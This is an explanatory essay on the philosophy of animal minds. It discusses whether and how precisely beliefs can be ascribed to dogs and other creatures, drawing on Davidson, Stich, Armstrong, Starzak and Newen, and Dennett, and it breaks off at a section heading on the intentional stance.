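# Ascribing Precise Thoughts to Animals and Simple Systems, and the Risk of Projecting Human Concepts

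## What does it mean to say exactly what an animal thinks?

People explain what animals do by ascribing thoughts to them. They say that a dog digs under a hedge because it believes that a bone is there, or scratches at the door because it wants to go out. Philosophers have argued for decades about how literally to take such sentences, and much of the argument is about precision. The words after "believes that" come from a human language, which can draw very fine distinctions, and it is not obvious that anything in the dog corresponds to them. The same worry arises for simpler creatures such as frogs, and for artificial intelligence (AI) models, whose internal states researchers label with English words.

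Suppose that a dog chases a cat across a garden. The cat runs up an oak, which happens to be the oldest tree there. The dog stops at the foot of the trunk, puts its paws on the bark and barks into the branches. (The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story like this to show that dogs think, and Donald Davidson turned it into a doubt, as Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025) recounts.) Someone watching from a window could report the dog's thought in several ways:

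- The dog believes that the cat is in the oak.
- The dog believes that the cat is in the tree.
- The dog believes that the cat is in the oldest tree in the garden.
- The dog believes that the small furry thing is in the tallest thing in the garden.
- The dog believes that what it was chasing is up there.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives similar rival reports of what a dog called Fido thinks. Each report fits what the watcher saw, but no two mean the same thing, and a person could easily believe one and doubt another. Asking exactly what the dog thinks means asking whether one of these reports, or a better one nobody has thought of, is correct.

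### Content and aboutness

The content of a thought is what the thought is about and how the thought presents it. Content is distinct from wording. *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as* gives the example of a German speaker who says "Es gibt Säugetiere, die Eier legen". A hearer who understands German learns that the speaker thinks that some mammals lay eggs, and an English speaker could have expressed the same thought without using any of those words. Because of this distinction, we can ask about the thoughts of a creature that has no words.

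Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", which has little to do with doing things on purpose. Daniel Dennett (1996), in *Kinds of Minds*, traces the term to medieval philosophers, who borrowed the Latin for aiming a bow, and notes that a thought can be about something that is not there. A walker who mistakes a horse for a moose has a thought about a moose, though no moose is present. If the walker mistook the same horse for a man on a motorcycle, the thought would be different and would lead to different behavior. Dennett holds that even a lock, made to accept one key, has a crude form of intentionality.

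Beliefs and desires belong to a narrower group, the propositional attitudes. The model case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* is "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown". The "that" clause expresses a proposition, something that can be true or false, and the verb describes Jill's attitude to it. If a farmer hopes that it will rain tomorrow and a cricketer fears that it will, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. Some sentences about minds lack this structure, such as "Jack fears Jill". Some philosophers and linguists would rewrite that sentence as "Jack fears that Jill will hurt him", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such rewriting controversial. This matters for the dog because "The dog wants the cat" commits a speaker to less than "the dog wants it to be the case that it catches the cat".

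W. V. Quine once suggested that the "that" clause works like a quotation, so that a mouse that fears the cat "fears-true" a certain English sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* objects that nobody has explained what it means to fear-true a sentence in a language one does not know. The same problem arises for people, since a Czech who speaks no English can believe that Superman can fly without having any attitude to English sentences. The standard view is therefore that the clause specifies a proposition, and the reporter just uses English words to specify it.

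### The substitution test

Logicians use two properties of terms to study how finely propositions differ. A term's extension is the thing or set of things it applies to, and its intension is the particular way it picks them out. In Dennett's example, "Chelsea Clinton's father" and "the president of the United States" had the same extension in 1995, Bill Clinton, but different intensions. His harder example is "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle", which necessarily apply to exactly the same figures, even though one term is about sides and the other about angles.

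For many purposes only extension matters. Classical logic lets us infer from *t₁ = t₂* and a sentence *φ(t₁)* containing the first term that *φ(t₂)*, the same sentence with the second term substituted, is also true. Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. But Lois Lane does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. She believes that Superman can fly, so by the rule she believes that Clark Kent can fly, which seems plainly false. Her ignorance explains why she does not draw the conclusion herself, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not explain how a sound rule could lead from two truths to a falsehood. The German logician Gottlob Frege, who raised the puzzle in 1892, answered that inside a belief report a name stands for the believer's way of representing the person.

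Sentences in which such a swap can turn truth into falsehood are intensional, with an s. Intensionality is a property of sentences, while intentionality is a property of minds and signs, and one can occur without the other. If someone's garage holds every Bentley racing car ever built and no other cars, "car in the garage" and "Bentley racing car" pick out the same cars. "A car in the garage might not have been a Bentley" is true, but "A Bentley racing car might not have been a Bentley" is absurd. Neither sentence is about anyone's thoughts, so a failed substitution does not prove that a mind is involved. In a belief report, it shows that the report conveys how somebody thinks of a thing as well as which thing it is.

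A neighbour who watched the chase wrongly thinks that the beech by the gate is older than the oak. She believes that the cat is in the oak, but not that it is in the oldest tree in the garden, although the oak is that tree. We can distinguish the two beliefs because she would agree to one sentence and reject the other, and philosophers commonly infer belief from sincere, reflective and competent agreement to a sentence. If we could replace "the oak" with "the oldest tree in the garden" when reporting her belief, she would believe both that the cat is in the oldest tree and that it is not. She would then be contradicting herself, when her only mistake is about the age of a beech. Her actions would also fit. If asked to fetch the cat from the oldest tree, she would carry the ladder to the beech, though even this evidence depends on her understanding the request.

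A dog can't agree to sentences, so if believing that the cat is in the oak differs from believing that it is in the oldest tree, when these are the same tree, something else must make the difference. It could be how the dog recognises the tree, perhaps by smell or by its place beside the shed, what the dog would do if conditions changed, say if somebody rubbed the cat's blanket on the beech, or some arrangement in its brain. Nothing that dogs ordinarily do seems to depend on the age of trees, which makes "the oldest tree" look like a poor report of the dog's belief. But little that they do seems to depend on a tree's being an oak, either. Some differences would also be hard to detect even with a great deal of testing. A creature that sorted triangles by their sides would make the same piles as one that sorted them by their angles, so the piles alone could never show which it was doing.

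### De re and de dicto reports

Someone reporting a belief may not care how the believer thinks of the thing it is about. Philosophers call a report de re ("about the thing") when it conveys which thing the belief is about, and de dicto ("about what is said") when it conveys how the believer thinks of that thing.

Quine's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* works through, is "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". This could mean that Ralph thinks there are spies, as most people do. Or it could mean that there is a particular person whom Ralph suspects, in which case the FBI might like a word with Ralph. In logical notation the difference lies in the position of ∃x, "there is an x such that":

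Ralph believes: ∃x (x is a spy)

∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

Quine himself distrusted the second formula. In his example, Ralph knows a man called Ortcutt in two ways, as the respectable mayor and as a stranger in a trench coat whom he saw creeping about at night. Ralph doesn't realize they are the same man, and he believes that the stranger is a spy but would never believe it of the mayor. Quine held that the question of whether Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy makes no sense until somebody chooses a way of referring to Ortcutt. Other philosophers have defended de re reports against Quine, though they disagree about where to draw the distinction. For animals, the most useful mark of a de re report is that it passes the substitution test, meaning that it stays true whichever correct name the reporter uses for the thing.

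"The oak is such that the dog believes that the cat is up it" is a de re report. If the oak is the oldest tree in the garden, the report stays true when "the oldest tree in the garden" replaces "the oak", because the description is the reporter's and doesn't imply that the dog has any views about age. David Armstrong argued that people ordinarily mean their reports of animals' beliefs in this way. On his account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the dog believes something of the form *Rab*, where *R* is the dog's own concept for the relation that English speakers call "up", *a* is its concept for the animals they call cats, and *b* is its concept for the things they call trees. The report doesn't specify what those concepts are like for the dog.

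People also describe one another's thoughts this way. If Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", nobody supposes that Alice thinks of Bob as "I". Yet a report that identifies only what a belief is about can fail to explain what the believer does. Brutus wants to kill Caesar, sees him standing to his left, and stabs him. If Brutus had mistaken the man for Cassius, it would still have been true of that man that Brutus wanted to kill him, but Brutus would not have stabbed him. Explaining the stabbing therefore requires knowing that Brutus recognised the man as Caesar. Explaining a dog's behaviour can likewise require knowing how the dog keeps track of a cat.

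### What a "concept" is

A de dicto report of the dog's belief credits the dog with concepts, and the word "concept" has several meanings. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, begin from the widely shared idea that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts. *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as* compares the relation between a concept and a thought to that between a word and a sentence. Philosophers disagree about what these building blocks are.

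Some philosophers think a concept is an ability. On this view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. A dog that chases cats and ignores hedgehogs meets at least part of that standard. Most cognitive scientists instead take concepts to be mental representations, physical items in the brain that refer to things in the world. In the best-known version, the language of thought hypothesis, these items behave much like words. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, she can conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. On this hypothesis, the same symbol for "taller" occurs in all three beliefs, and the arrangement of the symbols helps explain her inference. Dennett has objected that people believe many things without storing such a string of symbols. For example, most people believe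 that wild zebras do not wear overcoats, though few have ever considered the matter. On a third view, descended from Frege, concepts are abstract meanings, ways of presenting a thing that different thinkers can share.

The choice affects what counts as evidence. English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different sounds, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science they can do so without having any representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thinking. If a concept must be available for thinking and free to combine with other concepts, then sorting things correctly does not show that a creature has one. Animal researchers often use a weaker test, such as whether a response generalises across a category or whether an animal can learn an abstract relation like sameness. Honeybees that had learned to choose a corridor of the same colour as the entrance could also choose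 the corridor with the same smell without further training. *Animal cognition and the evolution of human language* uses "concept" in a similarly broad sense when it claims that animals have more concepts than their signals can express.

A biologist who says dogs have a concept of a tree and a philosopher who denies it may agree about everything dogs can do. But Margolis and Laurence don't treat the whole dispute as one about words, because each account of concepts brings with it a different view of how to explain thinking.

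### Three separate questions

With these terms in hand, the request to say exactly what the dog thinks breaks up into three questions:

1. Does the dog have states with content at all?
2. Is that content determinate, meaning that some fact makes one candidate right and its rivals wrong?
3. Can a sentence in a human language express it?

Finding an English word that fits an animal's signal doesn't settle whether the signal has content. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, describes how vervet monkeys have three kinds of warning cry, for three kinds of predator, and respond differently to each. An English speaker can easily supply a word for each cry, but *A twofold tale of one mind* denies that the cries have content. On the view it defends, a cry can be specific to one predator without representing anything as being the case. Content requires a practice of telling truth from falsehood,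 as checkmate requires the game of chess, and vervets have no such practice. Denying animals one kind of content need not mean denying them all mental life. Davidson denied that animals have beliefs and desires, but *Davidson on Believers* notes that he did not deny them every cognitive capacity.

A thought might also have indeterminate content. A small child who calls both dogs and foxes "doggy" points at a fox and says the word. Hardly anyone would deny that she has a thought about the animal, but there may be no fact about whether she thinks, wrongly, that it is a dog or, rightly, that it is a doglike animal. Having a language does not obviously settle such questions even for adults. According to Bennett, Quine denied that a speaker's words ever have one exact meaning.

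A thought might be definite even if no human sentence expresses it. In *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, the philosopher Jacob Beck (2019) discusses Sarah, a chimpanzee who spent most of her life as a research subject. Beck accepts that Sarah had thoughts but holds that English can only approximate them, because their structure differs too much from that of a sentence. Something similar happens when people remember faces. A witness may reject several close likenesses of a face she remembers and still be unable to put that face into words.

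Several well-known arguments move from one of these questions to another. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* examines what it calls the specificity argument, which starts from expression. According to this argument, if an animal cannot put its beliefs into language, nobody can state their content precisely enough for talk of its beliefs to make sense. Glock (2020), in *Determinacy of content*, reconstructs an objection by Davidson and Stephen Stich that starts from determinacy instead. The objection is that ascribing beliefs to animals is empty unless something counts as an animal's believing one specific content rather than another, and that nothing does for creatures without language. Both arguments need a premise linking belief to precision to reach the conclusion that animals have no beliefs.

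## If we cannot say what an animal believes, does it believe anything?

Any argument from imprecise content to the absence of belief needs a premise that ties the two together. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, supply one when they set out the reasoning they find in both Davidson and Stich:

1. Anyone who ascribes beliefs to an animal must be able to justify ascribing some specific belief to it, such as the belief that the cat is in the oak.
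2. Nobody can justify ascribing a specific belief to an animal.
3. Therefore nobody can justify ascribing beliefs to animals.

The demand for a specific belief arises because we use belief reports to explain behavior. If someone asks why the dog is barking at the oak, the reply that it believes the cat is up there and wants to catch it explains why the dog is at the oak and not in its basket, which the reply that it has a belief would not. The claim that nobody can justify such a specific reply is more surprising, since dog owners give them every day and are often right about what the dog will do next.

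Even if both premises are true, the conclusion concerns only what people have good reason to say. A dog might have beliefs that nobody could justify ascribing to it. Starzak and Newen therefore distinguish Davidson's position from Stich's. They read Davidson as arguing that animals have no beliefs, and Stich as arguing only that we could never say what animals believe. Other philosophers think Stich also argued that animals have no beliefs.

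### Malcolm's dog

In Malcolm's original story, from the early 1970s, the cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up the oak. Malcolm held that someone who said "He thinks that the cat went up that oak tree" would almost surely be right. The dog's mistake strengthens the case that it has a belief, because there is no cat in the oak for it to react to. Its behaviour makes sense only given where it thinks the cat is.

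Malcolm credited the dog with only some of what people call thinking. He was answering René Descartes, who argued that animals never use speech to declare their thoughts and that the best explanation is that they have none. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malcolm replied that this shows at most that animals lack thoughts of the kind that suddenly strike someone. In his view, a dog can think that the cat is in the tree without having the thought that the cat is in the tree. On Davidson's account of Malcolm, a creature thinks that *p* if it is aware that *p*, and it has the thought that *p* if it is also aware of being aware that *p*. This differs slightly from the first distinction, since a thought can strike people who do not stop to reflect on it. On either version, Malcolm attributes the more demanding state only to creatures with language, but he still credits the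 dog with its belief about the oak.

### Davidson on oaks, trees and missiles

Davidson turned the story against Malcolm in the essay *Rational Animals* (1982). He asked whether the dog thinks the cat is in the oldest tree around, or in the tree the cat climbed during the previous chase. Davidson found it hard to make sense of these questions, so he doubted that anyone could distinguish between different things the dog might believe. Belief reports are normally intensional, and he suspected that if reports about dogs are not, they may not be reporting beliefs at all, even though they contain the word "believes".

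Davidson did not think this settled the matter. Wright (1978), reviewing an earlier lecture that made the same point, thought Davidson had given up too soon. Suppose Fido's master is the president of a bank. If nothing could ever justify saying that Fido believes his master is at home, rather than that the president of the bank is at home, Wright thinks it is an open question whether Fido's behaviour gives either report any sense. If it gives neither any sense, the problem would be more serious than a shortage of evidence.

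But the fact that language can mark these differences does not show that belief requires language. Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that finding a feature they share, such as definite content, is not enough. One would also have to show that nothing except language has that feature. On Jerry Fodor's view, for example, an animal could think in an inner code with definite meanings without ever speaking or understanding a word. Roskies also doubts that all human beliefs have definite content.

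Davidson argued that the problem remains even for a de re report, which says only which tree the belief is about. Such a report still implies that the dog can pick out the oak in some way, and he asked what that way could be. To think of the oak as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. This is holism about belief, the view that a belief gets its content from its links with many other beliefs. Davidson applied it to people as well. *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich, 1979) quotes a passage in which he asks whether some of the ancients really believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star, and if people believe nothing of that sort, it becomes less certain that they are thinking about the earth.

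Davidson conceded that there is no fixed list of beliefs needed to think about trees, which makes his argument hard to apply. He says the thought that the cat went up the oak depends on beliefs such as that cats can climb trees and that the cat seen running a moment ago is still nearby. A dog that searches the garden for a vanished cat gives some sign of believing the cat is still nearby, but nothing dogs do suggests that they believe trees need water. Unless we know which beliefs are essential, we can't tell whether the dog has too few. We also can't require a complete set of human beliefs about trees, because no two people have exactly the same set. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers reject Davidson's holism because it seems to imply that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing.

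Davidson thought the arguments from intensionality and holism suggested only that there "probably can't be much thought without language". He also admitted that we successfully explain what dogs and even frogs do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and that we have no practical alternative. He replied that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain a missile's path than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an airplane and believed it could do so by moving as it did. This observer might be justified, but would be wrong. Davidson says he knows better because he knows that people with that desire and those beliefs designed and built the missile.

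But nobody designed the dog, and Davidson acknowledged that many animals behave far more like people than missiles do. The comparison shows that an explanation can be useful but false. To show that dogs have no thoughts, he had to find something that thought requires and only language can supply.

### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Davidson argued that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and that it must have a language to have that concept.

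Davidson defended the claim that believers need the concept of belief by appealing to surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, and I empty the pocket and find no coin. I might simply stop believing that there is a coin there. To be surprised, Davidson said, I must also notice the contrast between what I believed and what I now believe. This requires me to believe that my earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. He added that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind.

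The philosopher Donald Weiss described a case that seems to show such reflection without language. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and never meets another creature. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and finds that he still cannot hammer it into shape. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thought that anyone watching would have strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objected that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements already assumed what it was meant to show. But he agreed that if Arthur is surprised, Arthur has reflective thoughts and beliefs.

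So Davidson needed to show that a creature without language could not have the concept of belief. He argued that someone who has that concept understands that a belief can be true or false, and therefore that the world is as it is whatever anyone believes. People who talk to each other plainly understand this, since they can disagree about the same thing. Davidson admitted that he could not prove that talking is the only way to come to understand it, and offered an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance, whereas someone who can move can sight an object from two places and work out how far away it is. Two creatures who communicate about an object have something like those two viewpoints, and Davidson thought that the idea of an objective world comes from comparing them.

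Critics have attacked both steps. Peter Carruthers, whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks that surprise needs no beliefs about beliefs, so a creature can be surprised without thinking that it used to believe something false. On his account, a mechanism in the brain detects a conflict between two contents, that there is a coin in the pocket and that there isn't. The mechanism then widens the eyes, heightens alertness and directs attention to the pocket, and surprise is the creature's awareness of these changes.

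Roskies argues that "concept of belief" changes its meaning between the two steps. In developmental psychology, having the concept usually means understanding that other people can have false beliefs, and children pass the standard tests for this at about age four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. If the standard tests are right, creatures can have beliefs without the concept in this demanding sense. Some researchers think that other tests reveal an understanding of false belief in infants who can barely talk. If so, the concept does not require language.

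Davidson may have meant something weaker, such as a grasp of the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. Roskies thinks that surprise is evidence of this grasp, and that creatures without language can be surprised. Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. An intermediate sense would require the ability to ascribe mental states to others, and there is some evidence that apes and monkeys keep track of what others see and know. Roskies concludes that Davidson's argument is persuasive only because readers take the concept of belief in a weak sense when they agree that believers must have it, and in a strong sense when they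 agree that having it requires language.

Davidson could reply that Wynn's infants were startled rather than surprised, a distinction he drew himself. Perhaps their brains detected a mismatch, as Carruthers describes, without the infants having any idea that they had been wrong. This reply would protect the claim that the concept of belief requires language, but it would weaken the claim that belief requires the concept of belief. If infants can form and revise expectations without any idea of being wrong, Davidson can no longer rely on surprise and needs a new reason to deny that those expectations are beliefs.

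His appeal to communication also has a gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Robert Lurz's point that two creatures can compare their views of the world as long as each ascribes beliefs to the other, whether or not they are justified in doing so. The arguments from intensionality and holism show at most that it is unjustified to ascribe beliefs to creatures without language, and people plainly do it anyway. So these arguments don't rule out that one ape might ascribe beliefs to another.

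Couto (2022) thinks that Davidson's critics have misread him, and that he was a sceptic who held only that we could never confirm that animals think. On this reading, it is reasonable to say that Fido believes his owner is home, because this helps to explain why Fido is wagging his tail, but the usefulness of the explanation is no evidence that it is literally true. Couto can cite Davidson's remark in 1975 that he was offering a proposal rather than an argument. The reading is harder to reconcile with *Rational Animals*, where Davidson writes that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language". He admitted how little he had proved, but he was trying to prove that creatures without language have no beliefs.

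### Fido and the bone

Stich reached a different conclusion from similar materials. He first made a case for animal beliefs. A man sees his wife put some beer in the refrigerator. Hours later, he says he would like a beer and goes to get one. It is hard to imagine explaining this without mentioning what he wants and where he believes the beer is. The same kind of explanation fits a dog that sees someone put away a bone and later goes to get it, though the dog doesn't say what it wants. Because people and the higher animals are closely related and behave similarly, Stich thought it would be remarkable if such explanations were right for people and wrong for dogs.

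Stich then made the case against animal belief. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes outside and paws at the spot. Does he believe a meaty bone is buried in the yard? Fido doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale. He could not tell a real bone from a plastic one with a suitably flavoured soy coating, and nobody could explain the difference to him. Stich points out that we would refuse to ascribe beliefs about bones to a person this incurably ignorant of them. The same reasoning applies to "meat", "yard", "buried" and almost any other word we might use to describe what Fido believes.

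Stich's explanation of the difficulty resembles Davidson's, but uses similarity to us as the test. Davidson thought that a belief needs a background of mostly true beliefs, whereas Stich thought that we can state the content of a creature's belief only if the creature shares a large part of our network of beliefs. If it shared too few of them, we could not say what it believed, even if all its beliefs were true.

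### Armstrong's way out

Armstrong had already offered a solution by proposing that ordinary reports of animals' beliefs are de re. He held that the dog's belief has an exact content, but that we do not yet know what it is and animal psychologists might need generations to discover it.

Stich objected first that English has no form of words that works as Armstrong needs. A de re report lets us swap one name or description of a thing for another, but Armstrong also has to let us swap the rest of the clause, because the dog lacks our concepts of being buried and of being at a door just as it lacks our concept of a bone. He would therefore have to accept this inference:

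S believes that *Pa*.

For every *x*, *Px* if and only if *Qx*.

Therefore, S believes that *Qa*.

Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class. Suppose also that the people who are going to audit the class happen to be exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. The inference would let us conclude that Jones believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity, which no ordinary way of reporting beliefs allows.

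Stich regarded this objection as fairly superficial, because Armstrong could invent a verb that does what he wants. We might call it "star-believes", and define it as follows for a belief about two things, such as the dog's master and the door:

S star-believes that *Rab* if and only if there are terms *a′* and *b′* that refer to the same things as *a* and *b*, and a predicate *R′* that applies to the same, or nearly the same, pairs of things as *R*, such that S believes, de dicto, that *R′a′b′*.

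We could then truthfully say that Fido star-believes that his master is at the door, without knowing what *R′*, *a′* and *b′* are. But the definition assumes that some de dicto report of Fido's belief is true, and Stich's more serious objection is that we would not find one however much research we did.

Suppose psychologists discover that an object sets off Fido's response to bones when and only when it has a complicated combination of properties, *P*₁ to *Pₙ*, involving shapes, textures and organic molecules. Fido sees a bone with these properties, recognises it and tenses with anticipation. We have already rejected "Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him" as a statement of his belief. "Fido believes that there is an object in front of him that is *P*₁ and *P*₂ and … *Pₙ*" is even worse, because only somebody who knew a good deal of geometry and organic chemistry could believe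 that. Stich concludes that we can learn a great deal about Fido's concept through research and still have no sentence that states his belief.

He is right that the list is not something Fido thinks. But the research may not have failed, because the list may describe Fido's belief well without expressing it, a distinction Dennett draws. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, would keep using ordinary words but stipulate narrower meanings, so that a report ascribes no more than the animal's ability to discriminate supports. "Bone" in a report about Fido would then imply nothing about skeletons. This answers Stich's complaint that our word implies too much, but it doesn't show how Fido thinks of the objects he picks out, which a de dicto report is supposed to convey.

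Stich says we expect a belief to interact with perception, desires and other beliefs in the usual ways, and to have a content that we can state. The beliefs of the people around us meet both expectations, so we never have to ask which matters more. In animals, he thought, there are states that meet the first but not the second. He did not conclude from this that Fido has no beliefs.

If we say that Fido's states are beliefs, we must accept beliefs that we have no obvious way of calling true or false. It is also hard to say that Fido reasons well, because good reasoning tends to lead from truths to truths. If we say that they are not beliefs, whether a creature has beliefs depends on how much its network of beliefs resembles ours, which Stich thought no serious science of behaviour should care about. Even a human scientist of the distant future, explaining a theory unlike anything we know,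 would count as believing none of it. Stich thought the question is moot because our everyday concept of belief does not settle it.

### Flexible behaviour and rough reports

Starzak and Newen reject both premises of the argument. They first deny that we have to know what an animal believes before we can know that it has beliefs. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect the smell of oleic acid. If we know that an ant has registered the smell, we can predict almost exactly what it will do. By contrast, a human belief can lead to different actions. Knowing that Harry believes the sun is shining does not tell us whether he will go to the beach to get a tan or stay indoors to avoid skin cancer. For Starzak and Newen, a state is more like a belief the less it is tied to one response and the more freely it combines with other information and different desires.

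An animal can meet this standard in some areas of its behavior and not in others. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It can learn that a particular person who has approached before is harmless. But once it takes something to be a predator near the nest, the display is its only response, so learning changes what triggers the display but not the display itself. Vervet monkeys likewise have set responses to eagles, snakes and leopards, but they use what they know about one another's social relations in many different ways. Starzak and Newen conclude that no sharp line separates beliefs from other states.

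Researchers can run these tests without settling what the animal believes, which gives some reason to doubt that ascribing beliefs requires ascribing specific ones. But the tests would not have persuaded Stich or Davidson. Stich already accepted that Fido's states interact much as beliefs do, and doubted whether that was enough to make them beliefs. Davidson allowed that a creature without thoughts might discriminate, learn and respond to new stimuli as it had to old ones. Starzak and Newen explain better than either what these abilities consist in, but calling the resulting states beliefs is still partly a decision about how to use the word.

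Starzak and Newen also think that specific reports can be justified. They argue that Davidson and Stich set a standard that even reports about people do not meet. Davy comes home in tears after his first day at school, and his mother says that he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. This explains the tears even if Davy has no idea that the teacher is Mexican. No one shares all of another person's background beliefs, yet we explain what people did two thousand years ago by what they believed and wanted. When we say that a three-year-old believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we do not suppose that the child could define "uncle". We adjust for what three-year-olds are like, and the report still explains why the child has started painting a picture for him. Starzak and Newen think that we understand reports about animals in the same way, by adjusting for the species.

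Starzak and Newen give the example of a rat in a maze with eight arms. Rats can learn that if there is ordinary food in one arm in the morning, there will be chocolate in another arm at midday. Starzak and Newen ascribe to such a rat the belief that it will find chocolate in the second arm at midday, given what it found in the morning. They claim that the rat's state combines information about a kind of food, a place and a time, and that the rat can rearrange these elements when the maze changes, but not that it understands the belief as a five-year-old would. Describing the rat's belief this way is useful because it identifies those elements.

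This seems the best answer to the claim that nobody can justify a specific report. On this answer, a report only has to match how the animal thinks closely enough in the respects that matter to an explanation. Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), similarly defends an intermediate view, on which animals can have simple thoughts. It lies between the view that animals without language have no thoughts and the view that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree.

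### Desires, interests and rights

Wright infers from Davidson's position that if animals have no beliefs, they may have no desires either. When a cat scratches at the door of the food cupboard, we think it wants food only because we also think it believes there is food inside. If we cannot ascribe that belief, the scratching is no longer evidence that the cat wants food.

In 1980 the philosopher R. G. Frey used a similar argument against animal rights. He held that wanting something is believing that one lacks it, and that believing this is believing that a certain sentence is true. Animals without language cannot believe that sentences are true, so he concluded that they have no desires, and therefore no interests that people could have a moral duty to protect. The argument's weak point is the claim that what people believe are sentences. People who speak no English can share an English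 speaker's beliefs, so Frey would need a further argument to show that beliefs must be attitudes to sentences in some language.

Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, answered Stich's example in 1983. He granted that Fido knows nothing about anatomy, but argued that people and dogs share at least the belief that bones satisfy certain desires, such as a desire for a particular flavour. Fido shows that he has this belief by choosing bones when he has the desire. This is a sensible place to look for common ground, since a dog's interest in bones has much more to do with flavour than with anatomy. But if we take Regan's words as an exact statement of what Fido thinks, we credit Fido with the concept of a desire, and it is harder to believe that a dog has that concept than that he has the concept of a bone. Regan's words work better as a rough report of the kind that Starzak and Newen defend.

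Davidson saw no moral consequences in his view. In a footnote he says that he sees no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts or language than to those that have them, "on the contrary". Roskies is more worried, because people have long used claims that humans are unique to excuse cruelty to animals, including the abuses of factory farming. How much the argument about belief matters here depends on why one thinks it is wrong to mistreat an animal. Anyone who thinks it is wrong because it frustrates the animal's desires needs an answer to Frey. But those who object to hurting animals need only assume that animals can feel pain, which neither Davidson's arguments nor Stich's give any reason to doubt.

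## Must a thought be one particular thought?

Starzak and Newen answer the demand for an exact report by saying that a rough one is enough. Dennett goes further and argues in *Kinds of Minds* that it is misconceived to try to state exactly how an animal conceives of its situation, even when the animal plainly has something in mind.

### The dog's dinner

A dog walks into the kitchen and finds its dish full of beef. What does it think? Dennett sets out a line of reasoning that he regards as persuasive and wrong:

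1. If dogs think, they think particular thoughts, because a thought has to be some thought or other.
2. A particular thought consists of particular concepts.
3. No sentence of English or any other human language expresses exactly what the dog is thinking.
4. Therefore either dogs do not think, or their thoughts are inexpressible and we can never know them.

The third step looks strong when we try it on examples. To think that its dish is full of beef, the dog would need the concepts of a dish and of beef, and therefore others, such as bucket, plate, cow and flesh. English speakers can easily tell this thought from the thought that the bucket is full of beef, or that the plate is full of calves' liver. But if somebody swaps the beef for liver, a person who thought the dish held beef would be wrong, while it is hard to say that a dog who eats the liver just as eagerly was wrong about anything.

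We might try a less committal description, such as Dennett's last candidate, which is roughly that the red, tasty stuff in the usual eating place is not the dry stuff the dog normally gets. This avoids "beef" and "dish", but it introduces a colour, a negation and a comparison with what is normal. Any repair of this kind adds new concepts that the dog may lack, and a slightly different sentence will always fit the scene equally well.

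Dennett accepts that no sentence exactly expresses the dog's thought, but he denies that the conclusion follows. The thought may be inexpressible simply because expression in a human language "cuts too fine", and we may still be able to describe it completely.

### Expressing and describing

If Dennett is right, asking whether the dog thinks "dish" or "bucket" may be the same sort of mistake as asking whether the stick man in a child's drawing has laces or buckles on his shoes. The drawing consists of definite lines that anyone could measure, but it doesn't distinguish laces from buckles, so no amount of study would settle the question.

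On this view, the dog's state can be quite definite in its own way. The dog has particular ways of telling things apart, and Dennett says these combine into idiosyncratic "concepts". Expressing the dog's thought would mean giving a sentence with the same content, while describing it means explaining, in as many sentences as needed, how these ways of telling things apart work, individually and together. He claims that someone who managed such a description would know as much about what the dog thinks as we ever learn about another person's thoughts by talking to them.

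For example, such a description might say that a dog treats anything with a certain range of meaty smells as worth eating at once, and dry biscuit as worth eating when there is nothing else. It looks for food in one corner of the kitchen, whatever container stands there. If the corner is empty, it waits beside the person who usually fills the dish. This description uses the words "biscuit" and "container" without implying that the dog has those concepts. Stich's list of the properties that trigger Fido's response to bones would belong in such a description.

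English words can be too coarse, as well as too fine, to describe what an animal distinguishes. Dennett himself notes that some species can discriminate far more detail in certain domains than people can with their unaided senses. A dog, for example, might distinguish two smells for which English has one word. The distinctions dogs make may therefore not match the ones in human language. A writer can still describe them by adding chemistry where ordinary words aren't precise enough.

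### The intentional stance

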